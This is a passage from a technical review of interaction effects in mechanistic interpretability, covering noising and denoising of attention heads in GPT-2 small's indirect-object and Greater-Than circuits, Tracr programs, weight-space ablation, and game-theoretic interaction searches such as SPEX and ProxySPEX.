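The usual test case is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Both the circuit and the model are old, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues still consider the circuit the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model.

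### The indirect-object circuit and its backups

The task is the one with Mary and John. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the network should answer "Mary", the indirect object. It can do this by working out which name occurs twice and giving the other one. Kevin Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

- Three duplicate token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Two previous token heads and four induction heads obtain similar information by another route.
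- Four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on where the repeated name is, which keeps later heads from attending to it.
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against the right answer.
- Eight backup name mover heads complete the list.

Ablating one head at a time didn't reveal the backups. Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, then looked for other heads with a direct effect on the logit difference. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2%, a threshold they described as arbitrary, and that didn't belong to another group. Only four of the eight behave like name movers. Two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

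Few later studies ablate groups of heads like this. The experiment gives Vaidvanathan and colleagues labels derived independently of INT, so they can check whether INT's results match those labels.

### What noising and denoising each miss

Vaidvanathan and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt matches its clean prompt except that it has three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". For every head, they measured the denoising effect (PIE), the noising effect (NIE) and the difference between them (INT). The table gives one head from each group. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

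| Group | Head | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Backup name mover | L10H10 | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| Negative name mover | L10H7 | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |
| S-inhibition | L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| Induction | L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| Duplicate token | L3H0 | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| Previous token | L4H11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | +0.451 |

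The name mover L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by noising, which lowers the logit difference by 0.294. Another name mover, L9H6, ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6, one of the three main heads, harms the answer. The four backups that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

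Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising, in 19th place.

The corrupted prompts explain much of this. They contain no repeated name and neither "John" nor "Mary". Suppose a researcher restores a head that only indicates which position later heads should ignore. The later heads still have only Gary, Nora and Naomi to copy, so the difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Such a head will have a PIE near zero and an INT close to its NIE, whichever other heads it works with. The interaction is real, but the second factor may be the presence of "John" and "Mary" in the prompt rather than another head.

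L9H9 is different because its clean activation carries the name "Mary", so it can raise that name's score even in a run about Gary and Nora. Both experiments switch the head between the same two activations, so its INT of −2.281 comes entirely from how later layers respond in the two backgrounds.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues sort the heads into three groups. Heads with a negative INT contribute less when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, as most name movers and backups do. Heads with a PIE near zero and a positive INT contribute only in the right context. Heads with a negative PIE and a positive INT harm the answer, but less so on the clean prompt. These groups match the earlier labels fairly well. The main exceptions are three of the eight backups, whose INT is positive or indistinguishable from zero.

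### Which heads compensate for the name movers

Because INT doesn't show which other heads can replace a given head, Vaidvanathan and colleagues also measured the cross-interaction between each backup and the three name movers as a group, which equals the change in the backup's noising effect when the name movers are removed. The table also includes L10H7, the negative name mover.

| Head | Effect with name movers intact | Effect after ablating them | Change (xINT) |
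|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 (acts like a name mover) | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 (acts like a name mover) | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 (acts like a name mover) | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 (acts like a name mover) | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |
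| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.249 | 0.27 | about +1.52 |

Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have almost no additional effect when the name movers are removed. They look more like weaker name movers that are always active. The original selection could have included them because it was based on the size of a head's effect after the group ablation, not on how much that effect had grown. The two studies also used different methods. Kevin Wang and colleagues inserted average activations and measured only direct effects on the output, so the new figures don't prove that they misjudged these heads.

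L10H2 and L11H2 compensate, although neither closely resembles a name mover. L11H2 switches from harming the answer to helping it. Its cross-interaction with L9H9, the strongest name mover, is only 0.008, so a researcher who tested it with L9H9 alone would have missed its role.

L10H7, which isn't a backup, changes the most when the name movers are ablated. It normally pushes against the right answer, but stops doing so after the ablation. This hides about 1.5 logits of the damage, whereas the changes in the eight backups add up to about 1.1, ignoring interactions among them. Much of what looks like redundancy in this circuit may therefore be L10H7 no longer opposing the right answer.

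All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head have a negative cross-interaction (xINT), from −0.004 to −0.503. This fits the description of S-inhibition heads as using the earlier heads' output. But a simple chain would give the same sign, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of head form a conjunctive cause.

All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive xINT. For two helpful heads, a positive xINT would suggest that one backs up the other. Here it means that the negative name movers do only half as much harm without L8H6 (L10H7 goes from −1.25 to −0.62). Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, yet their cross-interactions with the same S-inhibition heads have opposite signs.

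### Ablating whole groups

Interactions can also be large between groups, which is why ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference less than ablating the circuit's 26 alone (3.68 against 4.75). The cross-interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads is −2.52. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is ablated, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Ablating all the heads had a smaller effect than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the pattern isn't an artefact of averaging.

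A group's contribution can therefore change from helpful to harmful. Faithfulness tests can miss this change because they measure the effect of heads outside the circuit only while the circuit is intact.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a clearer case of hidden joint importance in another GPT-2 small task, Greater-Than. For example, the prompt describes an event that lasted "from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the network should continue with a number above 41. The corrupted prompt replaces 41 with 01. The score is the average logit of the year endings above 41 minus the average logit of the rest. When the researchers replaced a single MLP layer's output with its average on the 01 prompts, the score fell by 0.374 for MLP 1 and by 0.517 for MLP 2. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the 0.891 sum of the separate drops.

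In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues described the early MLP layers of this circuit as a chain in which most layers rely on the ones before. A pure chain should give only negative cross-interactions. MLP 0 does interact negatively with each of the next three layers (−0.29 to −0.39), but MLP 2 interacts positively with both MLP 1 (+0.216) and MLP 3 (+0.134). Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP 2 partly compensates for its neighbours. The signs of all six interactions stayed the same when they inserted activations from individual 01 prompts instead of averages, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. However, it has not been independently checked, because nobody had previously ablated these layers in combination.

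### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

To see how much the choice of prompts matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads twice, by average noising effect and by average denoising effect, and calculated the rank correlation. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
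| Indirect object | the two names change places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | the starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small come from the same network and task. With three new names, noising ranks the induction head L5H5 second. When the two names change places, L5H5 and the other three induction heads drop out of the top 26. This is probably because the swap leaves a repeated name in the same place, so a head that encodes only that position has nearly the same activation in both runs. INT also nearly disappears on average, and with it the signature that marked the name movers and their backups.

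Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the prompts, which limits how large INT can be. They tested this link for six heads by gradually moving each head's activation from its clean value to its corrupted one, and INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

Another, simpler explanation for swapped names is that positive and negative values of INT cancel in the average. If the test set includes a pair of prompts in both directions, once with "Mary" as the right answer and once with "John", the four runs used to compute INT produce the same logits either way. But the right and wrong names have changed places, so the logit difference and INT both change sign. A head with an INT of +1.5 in one direction has −1.5 in the other, for an average of zero. Drawing names at random has the same effect on average, whatever the network does. A correlation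 of 0.919 between average effects is therefore weak evidence that the heads act independently.

The low correlations also call for caution, because a rank correlation gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones. In the main experiment on GPT-2 small, the denoising effects ranked 32nd to 123rd span only 0.014 logits, so much of their order is probably noise. Such noise can't explain L9H9's fall from first place, however, because its average effects have margins of error below 0.08.

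Those margins are narrow because they come from averaging 1,000 pairs, but the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than its average size. Noising L9H9 has an average effect of 0.294, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so it probably improves the answer on some prompts.

Miller and colleagues had already found similar problems with tests of whole circuits. The original study reported that the indirect-object circuit alone recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues varied the method, for example by ablating connections instead of heads, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below 0%. Scores also depended on which name came first in the sentence. Even with one fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points.

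### Programs compiled into transformers

A sceptic could test INT on a network whose mechanism is completely known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, creates such networks by compiling short programs into the weights of small transformers. Researchers use these networks to evaluate circuit-finding methods, since the program determines the correct circuit.

But compiled networks contain few interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from a public collection, and in 99 of them the magnitude of INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can therefore be nonzero only when an operation combines the patched variable with another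 variable that also differs between the two inputs. A method that does well on these programs has had little testing on the interactions found in GPT-2.

Even when a network's program is known, which components belong in its circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies an attention head with the positions of the characters. This connection looks irrelevant when its activation is replaced with one from another input, because positions are the same in every input. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information, which makes the connection look essential. Three automatic search methods seemed to make mistakes on this network, but only because researchers had graded them against the circuit for zero ablation.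 All three were perfect when graded against the circuit for the kind of ablation they used. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task.

### Replacing a contribution and removing it

Different experiments can also give conflicting results when there is no interaction. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares activation patching with weight-space ablation, which edits a component's weights so that the component can no longer write in certain directions, whatever the input.

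Suppose a network chooses between two answers by the sign of a score, which is the sum of its components' contributions. The score is positive on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. One component contributes 1 on A and −½ on B. Patching its activation from A into B raises the score on B from −1 to +½, which flips the answer. Removing the component raises the score only to −½, so the answer stays the same. Both results are correct, but they differ because patching measures the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while removal measures its contribution on B alone.

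The measured interaction depends on whether the researcher removes a contribution or replaces it with one from another prompt. Whether the researcher edits weights or activations matters little. Khemais proves that, for a single component, editing the weights gives exactly the same result as making the matching change to its activation. In five small trained transformers, the results of the two procedures differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error.

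Khemais also works out when removing components makes a network treat the two prompts alike, and calls this conditional collapse. Suppose the scores are +6 on A and −4 on B, and the removed components contributed +5 and −5. Both scores become +1, the midpoint between them, and the network gives A's answer to both prompts. In an additive network, both scores reach the midpoint only if the removed contributions are equal and opposite and account for the whole difference between the prompts' scores. Any two sets of components that meet these conditions therefore produce the same collapse.

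One of the small transformers seemed to violate this. It had to interpret a symbol either literally or through a fixed code, depending on a marker. After Khemais removed part of one head, the network applied the code in 93% of test cases where it should have read the symbol literally. After he also removed part of the same layer's MLP, it read the symbol literally in 97.7% of cases that required the code. This reversal could occur even if the head and the MLP didn't interact, though it looks like a strong interaction, because the contributions that the larger removal took away were far from equal and opposite.

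Khemais hoped that the size of an interaction would show when the additive model can be trusted, and measured it as the largest gap between the model's predicted score and the edited network's actual score. In the first 14 sets of components, the predictions were good whenever this gap was below 6.78 logits and poor whenever it was above 9.95, and no set fell in between. This cutoff failed on a larger test of 39 sets, 25 of them new. Nine sets broke the rule, and seven fell between 6.78 and 9.95. Three of the original 14 crossed the cutoff when Khemais measured them again on new inputs. Larger interactions still went with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

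*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) shows that a small total can also conceal larger interactions that partly cancel. For sets that spanned several layers of the same small transformers, the median total interaction was 0.30 logits. The part that arose between layers had a larger median, 0.59 logits, because it often cancelled interactions within layers.

In the same preprint, Khemais tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model, on five versions of the indirect-object task, each with different names. For each version, he used patching to select six heads or MLP layers, then set the same six to zero. The effects of the two procedures differed by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 means that patching fully restores the clean result.

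These gaps confirm that one experiment can't replace the other, but they aren't evidence of interaction, because an additive network could produce them too. Direct evidence of interaction comes from only three of the five selections, the ones that contained both a head and an MLP layer. In each, the effect of removing one head and one MLP layer together differed from the sum of their separate effects by 7 to 33% of the combined size of those effects. Khemais calls the results mixed. Both works are recent preprints by a single author, and the only test on a pretrained model covers five examples, so they are more useful for clarifying what each experiment measures than as evidence about language models in general.

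### Signs, sizes and constant powers

The evidence from GPT-2 small supports a limited version of the claim that interactions reveal mechanisms. The signs of PIE and INT separate most of the groups of heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found by other means, which would be unlikely if the signs were a random by-product of the prompts. But this is only one circuit, and it is unusually modular. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that when many components share several functions, INT will mix different relationships and be hard to interpret. Even in this circuit, the signs of INT did not identify which heads compensate for the name movers.

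The sizes of the interactions support much weaker conclusions about the mechanism. L9H9's INT of −2.281 comes from replacing the old names with three new ones, and swapping the two names instead would bring the average close to zero. A ranking of components by interaction strength therefore applies only to the kind of prompt pair used to measure it.

This is a problem for the idea that a cause keeps the same power in every context, at least if a head's power means its effect on the answer. Only one of the circuit's 26 heads has an INT statistically indistinguishable from zero. Cheng and Novick would correctly treat the other heads' changing effects as a sign of interaction, but a default assumption that fails this often isn't much help. Their fallback, contextual power, allows hidden factors to interact with a cause as long as these factors don't reverse its effect. L10H7 doesn't meet even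 this condition, since its effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27 when the name movers are gone.

What a head does at its own step might be a more stable power. A name mover copies the name it attends to, whether the prompt is about John and Mary or Gary and Nora. Whether the copied name then changes the answer depends on the other heads and on the names the researcher scores. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report the full set of signs for only one kind of corrupted prompt. Repeating the measurements with several other kinds, and looking at individual pairs so that opposite signs can't cancel, would show which signs belong to the circuit rather than to the chosen comparison.

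## Whether interactions can be found without testing every combination

Researchers studying the indirect-object circuit already knew which groups of heads to ablate together. In an unfamiliar network they would have to search for such groups, and there are too many possible groups to test them all. GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone form 2^144 subsets, or about 2 × 10^43.

In the worst case, interactions can't be found without testing every combination. Suppose the output changes only when a researcher ablates one particular subset of heads. Every other test gives the same result, so a failed test rules out only the subset tested. To search faster, researchers have to assume that networks aren't like this. They usually assume that only a few interactions matter, that each involves only a few components, or that the components of a large interaction also interact in smaller groups.

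### Interaction scores from game theory

The search methods use scores from cooperative game theory, which studies how much each group of players adds to a joint result. Most of this research involves masking words or image patches in an input instead of ablating components, but the mathematics is the same.

Let v(S) be the output when only the members of S are intact. The Harsanyi term of S, named after the economist John Harsanyi and also called a Möbius coefficient, is

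w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where T runs over all subsets of S. It is the part of v(S) that smaller groups inside S don't account for. The cross-interactions (xINT) described earlier are the same sums with the sign reversed, counted from the intact network instead of the fully masked one.

For a pair of components, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average the interaction contrast over all backgrounds, meaning every combination of the other components being on or off. Banzhaf weights all backgrounds equally. Shapley gives the same total weight to each possible number of components that are on, so the fully masked and fully intact backgrounds get more weight than the others. For a single component, the indices reduce to the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* that the Shapley value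 divides each Harsanyi term equally among its members.

Suppose the logit difference is 2 when only A and B are intact, 8 when A, B and C are all intact, and 0 otherwise.

| Score | A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Banzhaf | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A and C do nothing without B, so their Harsanyi term is 0. Both averages still give the pair a score of 3, because B is on in half of the backgrounds. A high average score for a pair can therefore come from a larger group that includes it.

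### The evidence that interactions are few

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued for several years that a trained network uses only a few interactions on any input. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes this contribution to the output. They prove that the Harsanyi terms add up to the network's output on all 2^n masked versions of an input with n words. This is true of any function, so it isn't evidence about networks. Their claim about networks is that most terms are close to zero, and that 10 to 100 are enough to approximate most networks they tested.

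They draw these terms as an AND-OR graph. Each AND node stands for a group of inputs that must all be present, and the top node adds up the contributions. Groups with inputs in common share nodes. On functions with known interactions, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, the strongest terms matched the correct groups exactly. On small networks trained to reproduce known AND-OR functions, the overlap with the correct groups was 0.97 to 0.98 out of 1.

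Inputs that can replace one another need many Harsanyi terms, so later versions of the method split the output into two parts. AND terms, counted from the fully masked input, explain one part, and OR terms, counted from the intact input, explain the other. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the split is

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T) and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T),

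with the numbers γ(T) chosen to make the total size of all the terms as small as possible.

In the group's most recent paper, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested image classifiers, a classifier of 3D objects and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using nine or ten inputs at a time. Ten inputs have about 2,000 possible AND and OR terms. Depending on the model, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 of them exceeded about 2% of the typical difference between the intact and fully masked scores. The 100 largest terms explained 99.7% of the variance in the outputs across all the masked inputs (R² = 0.997).

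Zhang and colleagues also explain why the terms should be few. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) had already set out to prove this for well-trained networks. The 2026 version requires the average output over all masks that keep exactly k inputs to rise smoothly with k. The resulting limit on the number of terms also depends on how far positive and negative terms cancel, which they measured instead of deriving, so the argument is partly empirical.

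Part of the reported sparsity comes from the method, which searches for the split with the smallest terms. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the terms found this way are sparser than the original Harsanyi terms for the same networks. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that sparsity depends on the values used to mask inputs, and they adjusted those values to increase it. An R² of 0.997 is less impressive than it looks, because a purely additive function of ten words would need only ten terms and a constant.

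Noise is another problem, because a Harsanyi term for ten words is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs. Independent errors of 0.01 in each output would typically produce an error of 0.32 in the term. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same method, warns that small noise can significantly affect the terms, especially those for large groups, and includes a step to remove the noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier search algorithm based on Harsanyi terms fails in practice for this reason.

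Zhang's group replies to such doubts partly by showing that the terms recur. A list of 100 interactions covered 83% of the salient ones in photographs of people with glasses and 69% of those in 3D models of motorbikes. In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) typically found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt in language models. Different models often shared the simpler interactions, and those they didn't share largely cancelled out. The terms are therefore unlikely to be mostly noise. But they are calculated entirely from outputs, so two models that respond alike to masked sentences will share them even if their internal mechanisms differ.

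The main limitation for someone studying components is that the experiments masked inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe the interactions as belonging to the whole network, not to particular neurons. Their first condition might also fail for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, once the indirect-object circuit has been ablated, ablating the other heads as well raises the logit difference, though the condition concerns only averages over many groups. The results for ten inputs also don't establish how the number of interactions would grow with 144 heads.

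### Recovering a few interactions from random masks

Calculating all the Harsanyi terms requires all 2^n outputs, so Zhang's method tests whether interactions are few but doesn't use this to save any runs. Kang and colleagues do use it. Their method, SPEX, searches for large Fourier coefficients, defined as

F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(S),

where S runs over all possible masks, each identified by the components it keeps. This is half the difference between the average output when an even number of T's members are on and the average when an odd number are on. Multiplying F(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index. Because each coefficient is an average, small errors in the outputs stay small.

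SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps:

1. The researcher picks eight random sets of components, each containing about half of them. Switching the components in some of these sets from on to off, or back, gives 2^8 = 256 masks. The 256 outputs aren't enough to calculate every coefficient, but they sort the coefficients into 256 bins and give the total in each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them. The researcher does this three times with different random sets.
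2. To identify the group behind a large total, the researcher repeats the runs with certain components switched in every mask. Switching component 7 reverses the sign of a coefficient if its group includes component 7, and otherwise changes nothing. Switching components one at a time would take n repeats. SPEX switches several at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code used in digital communication, so about 5 × log₂(n) repeats can identify any group of up to five.
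3. After identifying a coefficient, the algorithm subtracts it from the bins it shares with others. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, where the algorithm can identify it too. The process continues until nothing new turns up.

SPEX needs roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂(n) runs in total. For the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, this would be about 27,500 runs, which is more than the 10,296 pairs but far fewer than the 481 million groups of five. SPEX would therefore save no runs for a researcher who only wanted to test pairs.

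Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs, using movie reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well a formula fitted with the coefficients they had found predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. SPEX predicted up to 20% better than methods that score each word or sentence separately. It worked with around 1,000 inputs, while methods that list every interaction become impractical beyond about 20. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

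The SPEX paper warns that the method can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and it leaves a theoretical analysis to future work. SPEX also uses many runs of the model. When researchers later tested it with fewer runs, it identified influential inputs better than an additive model on only one of four datasets.

### ProxySPEX and the pruning of attention heads

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *ProxySPEX*, where they reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming what they call a hierarchy. They had noticed that when a group of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too.

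To test whether subsets of a group with a large coefficient also tend to have large coefficients, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning, and listed the largest coefficients. For each group on the list, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group was also listed. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases. Single inputs raise this figure because removing the only member leaves the empty group, which is nearly always on the list. A stricter measure, which counts a group only if all its subsets are listed, fell as the list got longer, but they still consider it strong support for the pattern.

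ProxySPEX runs the network on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A tree first splits the masks by the component that makes the biggest difference, then splits each half by another component that matters there. This suits hierarchical interactions, since the first component has to show some effect alone before the tree splits on the second. The researcher can then calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the network again. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy on two of the datasets.

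Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied three consecutive layers at a time, near the beginning, middle and end of the network, so each experiment covered 96 heads. For each set of layers, they zeroed 5,000 random subsets of heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. This took about two and a half hours on one H100 graphics processor. Testing every pair of heads once would have taken 4,560 runs, and testing every group of three would have taken 142,880.

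They used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to a given size, then tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. These models were more accurate than those chosen by an additive model or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets, at every size and in all three sets of layers. Modeling interactions can help because heads can be redundant. If two heads can substitute for each other, an additive model gives both the same score and tends to keep or drop both, although one would be enough.

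This is the most direct evidence that such a search can find useful interactions between components. It doesn't show that each interaction found is real, because a formula with some wrong terms can still select good heads. With 111 test questions, each accuracy figure also has a standard error of about four percentage points.

The choice of score also makes the results harder to interpret. As the comparison of baselines showed, heads that only add to a logit can look like AND or OR gates when the score is whether the answer is right. Butler and colleagues also scaled up the remaining heads in each layer to compensate for the missing ones. A head's contribution then depends on how many others in its layer are on, which creates some interaction within layers even in an additive network. They report that interactions, particularly within layers, become much stronger in deeper layers. They applied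 the scaling at every depth, so it probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but repeating the experiment with logit differences and no scaling would make the finding more convincing.

### What a stepwise search misses

A search that starts with single components and adds others can't find an interaction that shows no effect until all its members are tested together. Whether an interaction is hidden in this way depends on the baseline state from which the researcher measures changes. The table lists the nonzero terms, excluding the constant, for three gates with inputs A, B and C. The parity gate is on when an odd number of its inputs are on.

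| Gate | From the fully masked state | From the intact state | Averaged over random masks (Fourier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B AND C | three-way only | all seven | all seven |
| A OR B OR C | all seven | three-way only | all seven |
| Parity | all seven | all seven | three-way only |

Restoring one or two components from the fully masked state doesn't change the AND gate's output. Ablating one or two from the intact state doesn't change the output of the OR gate, the earlier example of three mutual backups. Random masks avoid both problems because each component affects the output for some settings of the other two. With either gate, all seven non-constant Fourier coefficients have a size of ⅛.

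ProxySPEX fails on parity functions, whose output depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. No single input or pair affects the output when averaged over the other inputs, so a tree's first split doesn't improve its predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on sums of parity functions, each involving five inputs. SPEX doesn't rely on a hierarchy and could in principle find these interactions. Nobody has shown that attention heads combine in this way, but the evidence for a hierarchy comes from words and image patches, so a hierarchy among heads remains an assumption.

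A more practical problem is that the coefficients of an AND or OR gate shrink as inputs are added, with a magnitude of 1/2^d for d inputs. Among 5,000 random masks, about 156 leave all the inputs of a five-way AND on, but only about five do so for a ten-way AND. A group of ten backups is just as hard to find, because the output changes only when all ten are off.

Interactions found with random masks are also measured in a heavily damaged network. Nearly all random masks of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would remove between 54 and 90 of them. A backup that responds when one head fails in an otherwise intact network may behave differently when so many are missing.

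### Grouping components first

A researcher can test fewer combinations by treating groups of components as single units. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so treating each layer's heads as one unit leaves 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test all of them. If two layers interact, the researcher can split each layer's heads in half, test the halves, and repeat until only a few heads are left. This takes a few dozen runs, compared with 144 to test every pair of heads across the two layers.

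The interaction between two groups is the sum of all interactions that include members of both. An AND and an OR can cancel in this sum, as described earlier, which makes the search stop too early. The search can also lose an interaction when it splits a group. Suppose A and B in one layer and C in another all back each other up. The two layers have an interaction of +1, but if A and B fall into different halves, neither half interacts with C.

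These failures are less likely if the groups reflect what the components do. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui et al., 2026) offers a way to form such groups, called CODEC. For each input, CODEC estimates how much each hidden unit contributes to the output using Integrated Gradients, which averages the unit's gradient as the activations move from a baseline to their actual values, then multiplies the average by the change in the unit's activation. CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder to look for sets of units that tend to contribute together, called modes.

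They applied this to ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 50,000 images. The modes matched object classes better than activation-based modes did, especially in the middle layers. A channel is a set of units that detect the same feature across the image. Removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in two modes greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. When only the most important channels were kept, the network could still recognise black widows but lost its ability to recognise other classes.

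Contributing together isn't the same as interacting. Two channels that each add 2 to the spider score whenever there is a spider would belong to the same mode, although neither affects what the other does. The contributions themselves don't distinguish the cases either. Take two units a and b that both go from 0 to 1, and three possible outputs:

| Output | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Interaction contrast |
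|---|---|---|---|
| ab (AND) | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| (a + b)/2 (additive) | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| a + b − ab (OR) | ½ | ½ | −1 |

Removing a whole mode measures the joint effect of its members. To find out whether the members interact, Melander and colleagues would also have to remove them separately and compare the effects.

The modes could still serve as candidate groups, but they would leave out some of the components that matter most for redundancy. A backup that is inactive while the main component works contributes nothing, so the two wouldn't appear in the same mode. Melander and colleagues also built their modes only from positive contributions, so a similar analysis of the indirect-object circuit would omit the negative name mover L10H7, which offset more of the damage from ablating the name movers than the backups did.

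### Interpreting a failed search

If a search finds no interactions, the first check is how well its formula predicts the effects of new masks. If it predicts them poorly, the search has missed something, perhaps because there are too many interactions, they involve too many components, or they have no hierarchy. Finding no interactions is then not evidence that the components act independently.

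A good fit rules out more, because the squared Fourier coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the output over random masks. If the standard deviation is 2 logits and the formula explains 95% of the variance, the squares of the missing coefficients sum to at most 0.2, so none is larger than 0.45. That limit is still loose, since for a group of three, a coefficient of 0.45 corresponds to a Banzhaf interaction of 3.6 logits.

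Large groups can be even easier to miss. Suppose ten heads back each other up, and ablating all ten lowers the logit difference by 5. A formula that ignored them would fail to explain only about 0.6% of the variance, and about one in 1,000 random test masks would turn off all ten. A search could therefore produce a formula that fits very well but omits a group that controls the answer.

If a search finds no interactions and its model fits well, that is evidence against interactions in small groups of components, but only for the score, prompts and kind of ablation used, and only when about half the components are ablated. It doesn't establish that testing components one at a time is reliable in the intact network. Positive results are easier to check, because ablating a suspected pair in every combination takes four runs per prompt, and a group of three takes eight.
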